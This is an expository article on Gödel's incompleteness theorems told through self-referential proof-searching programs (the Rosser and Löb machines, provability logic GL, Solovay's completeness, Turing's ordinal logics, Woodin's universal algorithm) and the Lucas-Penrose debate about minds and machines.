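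If ZF is consistent, adding the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that meets this condition but is not Σ1-sound. The new system falsely proves that a contradiction searcher for ZF halts, but it doesn't prove its own inconsistency. If it did, PA would prove "if PA is consistent, then ZF is consistent". Aaronson explains that this is impossible because ZF proves that PA is consistent, so ZF would then prove its own consistency.

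In order of strength, the conditions are

sound ⟹ ω-consistent ⟹ Σ1-sound ⟹ F does not prove ¬Con(F) ⟹ consistent.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Salehi credits the logician Georg Kreisel with the first published proof, in 1955, that an ω-consistent system can be unsound. Salehi also shows that Σ1-soundness doesn't imply ω-consistency, and neither does soundness for more complicated sentences, up to any fixed level of complexity.

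Logicians disagree about whether ω-consistency deserves its place in textbooks. Salehi quotes Craig Smoryński, who found it "pointless". Visser (2025), in *On a Question of Hamkins'*, writes that Gödel chose it because the notion of truth was somewhat suspect at the time. In his view Σ1-soundness is the better condition. It covers more systems, and the language of arithmetic can define truth for Σ1 sentences, so there is nothing suspect about it. But he likes the exact condition best, although he admits that it looks like assuming half of what one wants to prove. (Rosser's method avoids the whole issue by changing the program, so that consistency is enough.)

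### How much arithmetic F needs

The results about Z require different amounts of arithmetic. The table uses two standard systems weaker than PA. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has basic axioms about the next number, addition and multiplication, but no induction. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) adds functions and allows induction only for properties that a computer can check for any given number.

| Result | Assumption about F | Arithmetic that suffices |
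|---|---|---|
| Z never halts | consistent | Q |
| F does not prove "Z never halts" | consistent | Q |
| F does not prove "Z halts" | Σ1-sound | Q |
| F proves "Z never halts" ↔ Con(F) | none | PRA |
| F does not prove Con(F) | consistent | PRA |

Q suffices for the first three results because it is Σ1-complete. The other two need some induction for the general reasoning about runs and proofs behind lines 1 to 8. PRA is stronger than necessary. Visser works in elementary arithmetic, a weaker system, and remarks that even much weaker systems would work. F can also be a system that isn't about arithmetic, such as ZFC, which qualifies because one can define the whole numbers in it and prove that they satisfy the axioms of arithmetic.

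The logician Dan Willard constructed a family of consistent systems that prove their own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem does not apply to them because they are too weak to prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

The second theorem also depends on how Con(F) is written. Suppose we count a proof of a sentence only if no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If F is consistent, the same sentences are provable under this definition. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that F can prove its own "consistency" when it is defined this way. Con(F) therefore has to use the ordinary notion of proof, which Z's checker also uses.

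### Two misreadings

Z is an ordinary program in which each configuration determines the next, so its behaviour is determinate even though F proves neither that it halts nor that it doesn't. If F is consistent, then for every number n, Z has not halted after n steps, and F proves this. But F has no single proof that covers every n.

The misreading may come from other independent statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. ZFC can neither prove nor refute it if ZFC is consistent, and Aaronson reports that mathematicians remain divided over whether to accept it. There is no such choice about Z, because if Z halted, it would do so after finitely many steps, and F could prove that it did. If F is Σ1-sound, adding "Z halts" to F as an axiom causes no contradiction, but the axiom is still false.

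The theorem only concerns proofs in F, and some other systems can prove that Z never halts. F with the added axiom Con(F) proves it by line 8, and if F is PA, then ZF proves it because ZF proves that PA is consistent. The belief that no system can prove it is an instance of what the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as a common misunderstanding of Gödel's first theorem, which is about what particular systems can prove, not about what is provable in an absolute sense. The encyclopedia grants that ZFC is a special case, because a proof that ZFC's own Z never halts has to use methods beyond those mathematicians normally accept.

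## What changes if the program reacts to proofs differently?

Z halts if it finds a proof that it never halts, but it ignores proofs that it halts. This is why F', which is consistent but has its own inconsistency as an axiom, can prove the false sentence "Z' halts" without contradicting itself. If the program is changed so that it also loops forever when it first finds a proof that it halts, F's consistency is enough to guarantee that F can neither prove nor disprove that the program halts. A program that searches only for a proof that it halts, and halts when it finds one, does halt.

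### The Rosser machine

In 1936 Rosser replaced Gödel's sentence with a more complicated one, which amounts to "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter proof of its negation". Aaronson (2011), in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, a blog post, asked whether programs could do the same work, and Amit Sahai answered in the comments with the following program. Call it R, the Rosser machine:

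```
 1  program R:
 2      me = the text of this program
 3      for each proof in F, shortest first:
 4          if it proves "the program me halts":
 5              loop forever
 6          if it proves "the program me never halts":
 7              halt
```

Suppose F is consistent and proves "R halts". Then F has no proof of "R never halts", so R eventually reaches a proof of "R halts" and enters the loop in line 5. A proof in F can list the steps of the run up to the loop and then show that a machine in such a loop never halts. So F also proves "R never halts", which contradicts its consistency.

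Now suppose that F is consistent and proves "R never halts". Then F has no proof of "R halts", so R reaches line 7 and halts. By Σ1-completeness, F proves "R halts", so F is again inconsistent.

A consistent F therefore proves neither sentence. R finds neither proof and searches forever, so "R never halts" is true and independent of F.

The results differ because R enters a loop when it finds a proof of "R halts", which lets F prove, after finitely many steps, that R never halts. Z only continues searching after it finds a proof of "Z halts".

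The argument covers systems like F'. Somebody on a mailing list for logicians asked whether PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" might settle every sentence. Van Oosten (2013) replied in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?* that Gödel's argument for independence fails for this system, but Rosser's needs only consistency. Rosser's sentences also avoid the problem of false Gödel sentences. Assadi and Salehi prove that if F is consistent, every Rosser sentence of the form "this program never halts" is true, because the truth of such a sentence follows from its independence.

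Maimon and Matos give a version that halts without printing if it finds a proof that it prints something, and prints "hello" and then halts if it finds a proof that it prints nothing. If F is consistent, it can prove neither that the program prints something nor that it prints nothing. Like Z, the program halts if and only if F is inconsistent.

### Guessing instead of deciding

Aaronson proves Rosser's theorem using a variant of the halting problem that he calls the consistent guessing problem. A program that solves it takes a machine M as input and must answer "accept" if M accepts and "reject" if M rejects. If M runs forever, the program may give either answer, but it must give one.

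No program can do this. Suppose P did, and let D be a program that takes the text of a machine M, asks P what M does when given its own text, and then does the opposite. D always halts, because P always answers. Now run D on its own text. If P guesses "accept", D rejects, and if P guesses "reject", D accepts. Either way P is wrong about a machine that halts. (Aaronson set this as an exam question, and at least half of his students solved it.)

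Suppose F is consistent and settles every sentence. A program could then guess what M does by searching for an F-proof of "M accepts" or of its negation, and answering "accept" or "reject" accordingly. The search always ends. If M does accept or reject, F proves which it does, and since F is consistent it cannot also prove the opposite, so the guess is correct. The program would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, which is impossible, so no consistent F settles every sentence.

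The corresponding argument from the halting problem required F to be sound. Otherwise F might prove that a program halts when it runs forever, and a halting decider that relied on F would be wrong. A guesser is allowed to make this mistake. If we replace P in D with the proof search, we get a program that looks for proofs about its own behaviour and does the opposite of what it finds proved, as R does.

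Consistent guessing is unsolvable but strictly easier than the halting problem. Aaronson asked in the comments whether it was easier, and Andrew Drucker proved there that it is, after withdrawing a flawed first attempt. Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, gives another proof using oracles, which are imaginary black boxes that answer every instance of an unsolvable problem. If a program halts with every correct guessing oracle, an ordinary search can confirm this. Suppose guessing oracles could replace a halting oracle. Then an ordinary search could also confirm every case where a program with a halting oracle halts. A halting oracle could therefore decide which programs with a halting oracle halt, but a diagonal argument shows this is impossible.

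### Kleene's race

Aaronson had not seen his argument before, but a reader found essentially the same one in Kleene's 1967 textbook, and Aaronson now calls his post a popularisation of Kleene. Kleene had published a "symmetric form" of Gödel's theorem in 1950. *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (Salehi, 2012) presents it using two proof-searching programs, A and B, each of which receives the texts of both as input. Let φ be the sentence "A halts, and B has not halted before it". A halts if it finds a proof of ¬φ, and B halts if it finds a proof of φ.

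If a consistent F proves φ, then B halts after some number of steps t and A never halts. F can prove that A does not halt within t steps, so it proves that B halts first, which is ¬φ. If F proves ¬φ, then A halts and B never does. F can prove that B does not halt before A does, so it proves φ. Both cases contradict F's consistency, so φ is independent of F.

R requires F to prove that a looping machine never halts, which takes some induction. Kleene's race involves only finite runs. Salehi carries it out in a theory that has no addition or multiplication, only the order of the numbers, a way to code pairs, and the relation "program e halts on input x by time t".

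Kleene's earlier program T_j, from which we built Z, is not symmetric in this way, and *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* shows that consistency alone does not guarantee its independence. But the paper also reports Visser's result that, for each sufficiently strong consistent F, some program halts on the same inputs as T_j and consistency is enough to guarantee that program's independence. So the assumption we need can depend on a program's text as well as on which inputs it halts on.

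### "R never halts" is weaker than Con(F)

F proves "Z never halts if and only if F is consistent". For R, F proves only one direction, "if F is consistent, then R never halts", because the argument above can be formalized in F. Sahai notes that this gives another proof of the second incompleteness theorem, since an F that proved Con(F) would also prove "R never halts".

To see that the converse is not provable, let ρ be the sentence "R never halts". The argument above also shows, within F, that a consistent F does not prove ¬ρ. But "F does not prove ¬ρ" means that F remains consistent if we add ρ as an axiom. So

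F ⊢ Con(F) → Con(F + ρ).

If F also proved ρ → Con(F), then F + ρ would prove Con(F), and hence its own consistency, Con(F + ρ). By the second incompleteness theorem, F + ρ would then be inconsistent, so F would prove ¬ρ. A consistent F does not prove ¬ρ, so it does not prove ρ → Con(F) either.

The reason is that an inconsistent F proves both "R halts" and "R never halts", and R reacts to whichever proof it finds first. If it finds the proof of "R halts" first, R loops forever even though F is inconsistent.

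Maimon and Matos describe a pair of programs, Tweedledee and Tweedledum, whose halting sentences are also weaker than Con(F), and here the proof doesn't use the second incompleteness theorem. Each program searches for a proof that one of the two never halts. When they find such a proof, the program it is about halts and the other loops forever. A consistent F therefore cannot prove of either program that it never halts. But F does prove that at least one of them never halts, because they react to the same proof in opposite ways. If F also proved "if Tweedledee never halts, then Tweedledum never halts", it would prove that Tweedledum never halts, which it cannot do. By symmetry, neither sentence implies the other in F. Con(F) implies both, so it is stronger than each.

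### The Löb machine

The Löb machine, L, goes through all F-proofs and halts if and only if it finds a proof that L halts. If L halts, it has found a proof of something true, and if it doesn't, F has no such proof. Neither case leads to an immediate contradiction, so it isn't obvious from the definition whether L halts, or whether the answer depends on details of F.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked the corresponding question about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered it in 1955 with a more general theorem: if F proves "if φ is provable in F, then φ", then F already proves φ.

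One can prove this with another program, which Maimon and Matos call LOB. Given a sentence φ, let P be a program that searches for an F-proof of "if P halts, then φ" and halts if it finds one. Suppose that F proves Prov(φ) → φ, where Prov(φ) again says that there is an F-proof of φ. Then F proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P halts → Prov(P halts → φ) | P halts only if it finds this proof |
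| 2 | P halts → Prov(P halts) | writing out a halting run gives a proof |
| 3 | P halts → Prov(φ) | combine the two proofs from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Prov(φ) → φ | the assumption |
| 5 | P halts → φ | lines 3 and 4 |

Line 5 is the sentence P is searching for. Since F proves it, P finds the proof and halts. F then proves "P halts" by Σ1-completeness, and from this and line 5 it proves φ.

The second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". The assumption is then that F proves "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", a statement equivalent to Con(F), and the conclusion is that F proves 0 = 1.

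If F is sound, Prov(φ) → φ is true for every φ, but F can prove it only for those φ that it proves anyway. (This is an obstacle for an agent that wants to rely on whatever a successor proves in the same system.)

L satisfies the assumption of Löb's theorem. From L's text, F can prove that if there is a proof of "L halts", L will find one and halt:

F ⊢ Prov(L halts) → L halts.

F proves "L halts" by Löb's theorem, so L finds a proof and halts. L halts even if F is inconsistent, because an inconsistent F proves everything, including "L halts".

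The first proof that L finds must use a general argument, such as Löb's. It cannot be a written-out record of L's run, because that record would have to include L checking the same proof, which would make the record longer than itself.

Löb's theorem also accounts for the difference between R and Z. F proves that if F is consistent, it does not refute "R never halts". Suppose F proved the same about Z, or equivalently about Con(F), so that

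F ⊢ Con(F) → ¬Prov(¬Con(F)).

If F proved Con(F) → ¬Prov(¬Con(F)), it would also prove the contrapositive, Prov(¬Con(F)) → ¬Con(F), and so by Löb's theorem it would prove its own inconsistency. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) uses this step in a proof about more general principles. So unless F proves ¬Con(F), it cannot derive the independence of "Z never halts" from Con(F) alone.

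Suppose we change L so that it halts if it first finds a proof that it halts, and loops if it first finds a proof that it never halts. Assadi and Salehi report that whether F settles sentences of this type depends on how proofs are coded. With some standard codings, F leaves some of these sentences unsettled, and with others it settles them all.

### Provability as a modal operator

The arguments about Z and L use few facts about proofs. Provability logic isolates these facts by writing □A for "F proves A" and ⊥ for a contradiction, so that Con(F) becomes ¬□⊥. Its standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Apart from ordinary propositional logic, GL has these principles:

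| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| from A, infer □A | if F proves A, F proves that it does |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | F's theorems include what follows from them |
| □A → □□A | F proves the first principle about itself |
| □(□A → A) → □A | Löb's theorem, proved within F |

We can describe Z and L by equations in which a sentence p appears on both sides. If p is "Z never halts", then p ↔ ¬□p. If p is "L halts", then p ↔ □p. In GL, every equation p ↔ A(p) has a solution that doesn't mention p, if p occurs in A only inside a box. The solution is unique up to provable equivalence in GL.

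| Sentence p | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Z never halts | p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥, which is Con(F) |
| L halts | p ↔ □p | any theorem, such as 0 = 0 |
| P halts | p ↔ □(p → φ) | □φ |

One can check the first solution by substituting it for p, which gives ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥. This means that F is consistent if and only if it does not prove its own consistency. The left-to-right direction is the second incompleteness theorem, and the right-to-left direction holds because an inconsistent system proves everything.

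Because of this uniqueness, two versions of Z for the same F have equivalent halting sentences even if they are written in different programming languages and search in different orders, as long as F can prove the equation for each of them. The Rosser machine has no such equation in GL, because its behaviour depends on which of two proofs comes first. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that Rosser's argument uses individual proofs, while the box means only that some proof exists.

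Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked most of this by computer in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. Their proofs in the language Lean include both incompleteness theorems, Rosser's version, which assumes only consistency, Löb's theorem, and the existence and uniqueness of solutions in GL. They also include Robert Solovay's theorem that GL is complete.

### Solovay's function

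In 1976 Solovay proved that GL includes every law of provability in PA. If GL does not prove a formula, replacing the formula's letters with suitable sentences of arithmetic gives a sentence that PA does not prove. The same holds for every Σ1-sound F that contains enough arithmetic. Provability in a system like F' obeys an additional law, □⊥, because the system proves its own inconsistency.

GL is decidable, as *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) notes. So a program can decide which general laws hold for provability in PA, even though no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

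Solovay started from the fact that any formula GL doesn't prove fails in some finite model. Such a model consists of finitely many positions, some of them above others, and specifies which letters are true at each position. The formula □A is true at a position if A is true at every position above it. Solovay translated this picture into arithmetic with a function that moves through the positions:

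1. The function starts at an extra position, 0, below all the others.
2. At each stage it examines the next F-proof.
3. If this proves that the function does not end up at position j, and j is above the current position, the function moves to j. Otherwise it stays where it is.

The function only moves upwards through finitely many positions, so it must eventually stop moving. It is defined in terms of proofs about itself, which is possible for the same reason that Z can refer to its own text. *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014), which adapts the method to a system with a weaker logic, describes Solovay's function as climbing the order in this way.

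If position 1 is the only position above 0, the function is Z in another form. "The function does not end up at position 1" then means that it never moves, so it moves if and only if it finds a proof that it never moves.

If F is Σ1-sound, the function stays at 0 forever, whatever the model. Suppose it came to rest at some other position j. It would have moved there because F proved that it does not end up at j. F would also prove that the function reaches j, by writing out the run, so F would prove that the function later leaves j. That claim is false, and a Σ1-sound F never proves a false claim that something happens after finitely many steps.

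But F cannot rule out any of the other positions. If F proved that the function does not end up at j, the function would find the proof and move from 0 to j. So for each j, F is consistent with the claim that the function ends up there. Solovay translated each letter as "the function ends up at a position where this letter is true". If the function ends up at the position where the original formula fails, the translation is false. F cannot rule this out, so it does not prove the translation.

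For four decades, every proof of Solovay's theorem relied on self-referential sentences of this kind, until *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) gave a proof without them.

### The four programs compared

The assumptions in this table are sufficient for both the behaviour and the claim about what F proves. Consistency alone implies that the contradiction searcher and Z never halt and that F does not prove this.

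| Program | Halts if it finds | Actual behaviour | What F proves about its halting | Assumption about F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction searcher | a proof of a contradiction | never halts | neither that it halts nor that it doesn't | Σ1-sound |
| Z | a proof that Z never halts | never halts | neither, but it halts if and only if the contradiction searcher does | Σ1-sound |
| Rosser machine | a proof that it never halts, before any proof that it halts | never halts | neither, but it never halts if F is consistent | consistent |
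| Löb machine | a proof that it halts | halts | that it halts | none |

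## How can anyone know that Z never halts?

F proves that if F is consistent, then Z never halts. But if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so to know that Z never halts, we need some other reason to believe that F is consistent.

### Reasons to accept Con(F)

For PA, the obvious reason is that its axioms are true. They describe the whole numbers, and the rules of proof lead from truths only to truths, so PA never proves a contradiction. Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, grants that questions about whole numbers may well have definite answers. He finds the same argument much weaker for ZF, because it assumes that there is a definite world of sets for the axioms to describe. Even Gödel, one of the foremost defenders of such a world, had doubts in the 1930s. Feferman quotes a lecture in which Gödel said that the axioms of set theory, read as meaningful statements,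 presuppose a kind of Platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind" and does not even convince us that they are consistent. (Platonism is the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us.)

One can also argue for Con(F) without deciding what F is about. David Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of mathematics using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this, but soon after it was published, Gerhard Gentzen found a consistency proof for PA. According to Walsh's *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), nearly everyone regards the principles in this proof as elementary, except the principle that the ordinal ε₀ is well-founded.

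Ordinals continue counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and much later by ω², ω^ω and higher towers of ω. The ordinal ε₀ comes after all the finite towers. It is well-founded if every descending sequence of ordinals below it ends after finitely many steps. Gentzen assigned ordinals below ε₀ to proofs in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give an endless descending sequence, so if ε₀ is well-founded, PA has no proof of a contradiction.

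PA cannot prove that ε₀ is well-founded, since it would then prove its own consistency. Gentzen's proof therefore helps only people who find the well-foundedness of ε₀ more convincing than Con(PA). Feferman makes the same point about every proof that reduces one system's consistency to another's. Such a proof is progress when we have better reasons to accept the second system. He says that all the mathematics science uses appears to fit into a system that reduces to PA in this way. But no one has extended Gentzen's method to ZF. Walsh reports that it has not even been extended to the full standard theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which is far weaker than ZF.

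Much of the evidence for ZF and ZFC is that mathematicians have used them for about a century without finding a contradiction. Walsh also describes a pattern among systems that arise in practice. Of any two, the consistency of one implies the consistency of the other, and the strong ones agree about arithmetic. Some extensions of ZFC contradict each other about sets, but no known natural extensions disagree about which programs halt. We would expect this if they were all correct about programs. However, logicians can easily construct artificial systems that break the pattern, and nobody has a precise definition of "natural". Walsh allows that the pattern might be an illusion due to a shortage of examples.

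### Proving it in a stronger system

We could also add Con(F) to F as an axiom and call the result F₁. F₁ proves that Z never halts, but it has its own program Z₁, which searches for an F₁-proof that Z₁ never halts. To prove that Z₁ never halts, we can add Con(F₁) to get F₂, and so on. If F is Σ₁-sound, each system in this sequence proves more than the one before, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes.

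Consistency alone is not enough for this. In Feferman's example, F is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This F is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so F₁ is inconsistent.

Somebody who doubts Con(F) has no reason to accept F₁. It is more interesting to prove Con(F) in a system that does not simply assume it, as Carneiro (2026) does for ZF in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*. He works in the type theory of Lean, a foundation for mathematics based on types instead of sets, and uses two of Lean's universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. The proof assumes excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, but not the axiom of choice or any other axiom of Lean. It is about 2,000 lines long, and Lean has checked it. This type theory, with excluded middle, therefore proves that neither the contradiction searcher for ZF nor ZF's own Z ever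 halts.

It was natural to expect Lean's type theory without choice to be much weaker than ZF. Type theory can represent a set as a tree with one branch for each member, where each member is also a tree. Most of ZF's axioms hold for these trees, but Replacement is difficult. Under Replacement, if a rule pairs each member of a set with exactly one object, those objects also form a set. To build that set in Lean, we need a function that outputs the objects. A proof that exactly one object exists for each member doesn't give us that function unless we assume choice or something similar.

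Carneiro builds the missing objects by a kind of recursion that Lean allows along any relation that has no infinite descending chains. If this always works, the trees satisfy Replacement. If it fails, it fails at some level of the hierarchy of sets, and the sets below that level already satisfy all the axioms of ZF. In both cases ZF has a model, so it is consistent.

Whether this proof is a reason to believe Con(ZF) depends on whether one trusts the type theory more than ZF. Carneiro points out that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove the type theory consistent. The standard consistency proof for the type theory uses inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The proof of Con(ZF) therefore offers little to people who doubt ZF because of its very large infinite sets, but more to those who find types clearer than sets. It is still open whether one can do without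 excluded middle.

Lean is even stronger with the axiom of choice and all its universes. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean then proves exactly the same arithmetical statements as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The two systems therefore settle the same questions about halting. If they are consistent, neither can prove that a program searching for a contradiction in either system never halts.

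Bresolin and Mamino wanted more than a proof that each of the two systems is consistent if the other is. They note that ZFC is consistent if and only if ZFC with the added axiom ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent, yet a proof in the extended system would hardly persuade anyone. If ZFC is consistent, the extended system wrongly proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will halt.

### Turing's sequence of systems

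In 1939 Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, made a method out of adding consistency statements. In modern notation, and starting from PA, the sequence begins like this:

| System | Axioms |
|---|---|
| PA₀ | PA |
| PAₙ₊₁ | PAₙ and Con(PAₙ) |
| PA_ω | the axioms of all the PAₙ together |
| PA_ω₊₁ | PA_ω and Con(PA_ω) |

The sequence continues through larger ordinals, but Turing proved that for every program that never halts, some version of PA_ω₊₁ already proves that it never halts. This seems to mean that we could learn that any such program never halts just by accepting one consistency statement after another.

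The catch is in the words "some version". PA_ω has infinitely many axioms, so to write down Con(PA_ω) we have to choose a program that lists them. Many programs produce the same list, but PA may be unable to prove that they do. A simpler example shows how to exploit this. Take any program M that never halts, and list the axioms of PA as follows:

1. List the next axiom of PA.
2. Run M for one more step.
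3. If M has halted, add "0 = 1" to the list. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Because M never halts, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA. Let C be the statement that the axioms on this list are consistent. PA proves that if M halts, the list contains "0 = 1", which would make C false. So PA with C as an added axiom proves that M never halts.

C states the consistency of a list of axioms that is in fact PA, but we can recognise the list as PA only if we already know that M never halts. Trusting PA is therefore not enough reason to accept C. Turing's theorem relies on the same kind of trick. Walsh judges that the consistency statements contribute nothing to it, because the truth we want to prove is already hidden in the description of the axioms. Turing knew this, and Walsh quotes his remark that the theorem is "of no value". It would give a proof of Fermat's last theorem, if that was true,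 but only by assuming it.

In 1962 Feferman extended the result to all true statements of arithmetic by adding a stronger principle at each stage: for every property φ and every number n, if the system proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that his proof also uses descriptions of the systems that we can recognise as correct only if we already know that the statement being proved is true. They add that no single version of the sequence can prove every true statement of the form "M never halts". A version that did would be a consistent system whose axioms a program can list, so it would have its own Z.

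### Models in which Z halts

If F is Σ1-sound, F with the added axiom "Z halts" has a model in which Z halts after a nonstandard number of steps, one larger than every ordinary number. Z's run in the model agrees with its real run at every ordinary step. Subtracting 1 from a nonstandard number always gives another nonstandard number, so there is no first nonstandard step at which the run could start to go wrong. The proof that Z finds in the model is coded by a nonstandard number, so nobody could write it out as a finite sequence of sentences, as they could a real proof.

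We cannot rule out nonstandard numbers by adding better axioms of the usual kind. To see why, we can add a new symbol c to PA, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number would satisfy all of those. So if PA is consistent, the extended system is too. It therefore has a model, and c is nonstandard in that model. The same argument works for any consistent F. Stating induction for all properties of numbers, not just those the language can express, does rule out nonstandard numbers. But as Feferman notes, no system with checkable proofs captures everything that follows from this stronger induction.

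A strong enough system can describe both kinds of numbers. Bresolin and Mamino observe that Lean can construct a model of ZFC with the added axiom ¬Con(ZFC). The contradiction searcher for ZFC halts in this model, even though Lean proves that it never halts. These results are consistent because the model's "whole numbers" are not the ones Lean uses to count steps.

### Woodin's universal algorithm

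Z either halts or doesn't, so its behaviour can vary between models in only one way. The set theorist Hugh Woodin found a program whose behaviour varies much more. If PA's axioms are true, the program never prints anything. But for every finite list of numbers, there is a model of PA in which it prints exactly that list.

Hamkins (2018), in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*, gives a simplified version, which we can call U. It works in stages, numbered from 0. At stage n it searches for a proof in PA of a sentence of the form

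"Stage n is not the last stage at which U prints something, or U does not print the list s at that stage."

If U finds such a proof, it prints s and goes on to stage n + 1. If it finds none, it searches forever. Each proof may use only axioms from an initial part of PA's list, and this part must be shorter at each stage than at the one before. Since this part can't keep shrinking forever, U succeeds at only finitely many stages, and PA can prove this.

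Suppose U really printed something. Then there would be a last successful stage, at which U printed some list s. But U printed s only because it had found a proof in PA that this was not the last successful stage, or that s was not the list. PA would then have proved something false, so if PA's axioms are true, U prints nothing.

For any list, such as 3, 1, 4, PA cannot refute the statement that U prints that list at stage 0 and then nothing more. If it could, U would find the refutation and print something. The statement is therefore consistent with PA, so it is true in some model of PA. Hamkins also shows that we can always continue the list. If U prints 3, 1, 4 in a model, we can add larger numbers to get a new model in which it prints 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, or any other continuation.

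Hamkins describes this as running the program in the right universe. But a computer takes only ordinary steps, so U never prints anything on any computer we build. We can't infer anything about what U does from the fact that PA is consistent with U printing a given list. The same is true of Z and the sentence "Z halts". Woodin's original program is even closer to Z than U is, because Rasmus Blanck and Ali Enayat proved that it prints something in exactly those models where PA is inconsistent. Hamkins and Woodin later presented a counterpart for set theory in *The universal finite set* (2017).

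### Do people see what F cannot prove?

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. He claimed that for any machine supposed to equal a human mathematician, there is a truth that the mathematician can see but the machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books and extended it to draw conclusions about consciousness and quantum physics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

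Penrose's version, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), is about programs that never halt. Suppose A is a program that takes two numbers, q and n, and halts only if program q never halts on input n. A is meant to contain every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program never halts. If we take T_j, the program from which we built Z, and replace its search through F-proofs with A, we get a program, number k, that on input k runs A on the pair (k, k). Like T_j, program k never halts on its own number, and A never establishes this. Penrose concludes that A does not contain all our methods, because we have just established something that A does not.

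The argument assumes that A is sound, meaning that it halts only when it should. Unless we know this, we can conclude only that program k never halts if A is sound. Penrose concludes only that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm that they can know to be sound. His critics largely accept this, but they dispute whether our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm that we cannot recognise as sound.

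Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if a sound system F captured our reasoning, we could prove "if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", but not that F is consistent. He sees nothing odd in this, because F might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think we could recognise such a system as consistent even if somebody showed it to us.

Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, imagines a program printed in a volume the size of the New York telephone book. The program might generate exactly the rules that mathematicians accept, and they might see that each rule is sound, yet be unable to tell that the program generates only such rules. Putnam argues that Penrose considers programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long to write down, but misses those that can be written down but are too complex to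 understand fully.

Penrose had replied to this kind of objection in his book. Any such program corresponds to a formal system with axioms and rules, and he found it implausible that mathematicians would depend on a rule whose validity they cannot see. Chalmers answers that translating the program into a formal system does not simplify it, since one of the resulting rules might be as complicated as the whole brain process it came from. Replying to critics, Penrose (1996) grants that an unrecognisable algorithm is logically possible but considers it far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond the reach of ZF, and he does not see how natural selection could have produced it, since our ancestors had no use for such mathematics. His argument now depends on claims about plausibility and evolution that do not follow from Gödel's theorem.

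Lucas answered the objection by demanding that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind vouch for its consistency. Otherwise, he said in a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, there was no reason to take the model seriously. But people can vouch for a machine's consistency without proving it by the machine's own methods. Chalmers points out that we might learn that F is consistent through observation, for example by studying brains. This would not conflict with Gödel's theorem, which limits only what F can prove with its own resources.

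Real mathematicians also make mistakes, so the set of everything they have ever claimed is inconsistent. Penrose answers that they can correct their errors, and that his argument is about what they could see in principle. Putnam objects that a program that simulates this would have to be able to retract statements, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems*, extends the theorem to cover them by counting only the statements that a program outputs at some point and never withdraws. If these include basic arithmetic and meet a condition similar to Σ1-soundness, one can construct a true sentence that does not follow from them. So allowing for errors does not avoid incompleteness, but the result still depends on an assumption about how reliable the reasoner is in the long run.

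### The "I am F" argument

Chalmers thought that most readers had missed a better argument near the end of Penrose's long chapter. It does not require us to recognise F as sound by examining it. In outline, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my methods of proof.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F⁺ be F with the added axiom "I am F". By my supposition this axiom is true, so F⁺ is sound too.
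4. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F⁺ is true, and F⁺ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F⁺ should be able to do whatever I can do with that supposition.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers locates the problem in step 2. Using an argument he credits to Daryl McCullough, he shows that any reasoner, machine or not, who is certain of being consistent runs into a contradiction. Let □A mean that the reasoner believes A with certainty, and suppose that □ obeys the first three principles of GL. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem then applies, using a sentence G for which the reasoner can prove G ↔ ¬□G. A reasoner who asserts ¬□⊥, "my beliefs are consistent", can derive G and so assert □G, which contradicts G. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound, but cannot know it with the certainty that Penrose's argument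 needs.

Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if the reasoner may assert only that a particular computation halts or never halts. His example is an imaginary oracle that always answers such questions correctly. It can trust its own answers without contradiction, because "all my answers are correct" is not a statement it may assert.

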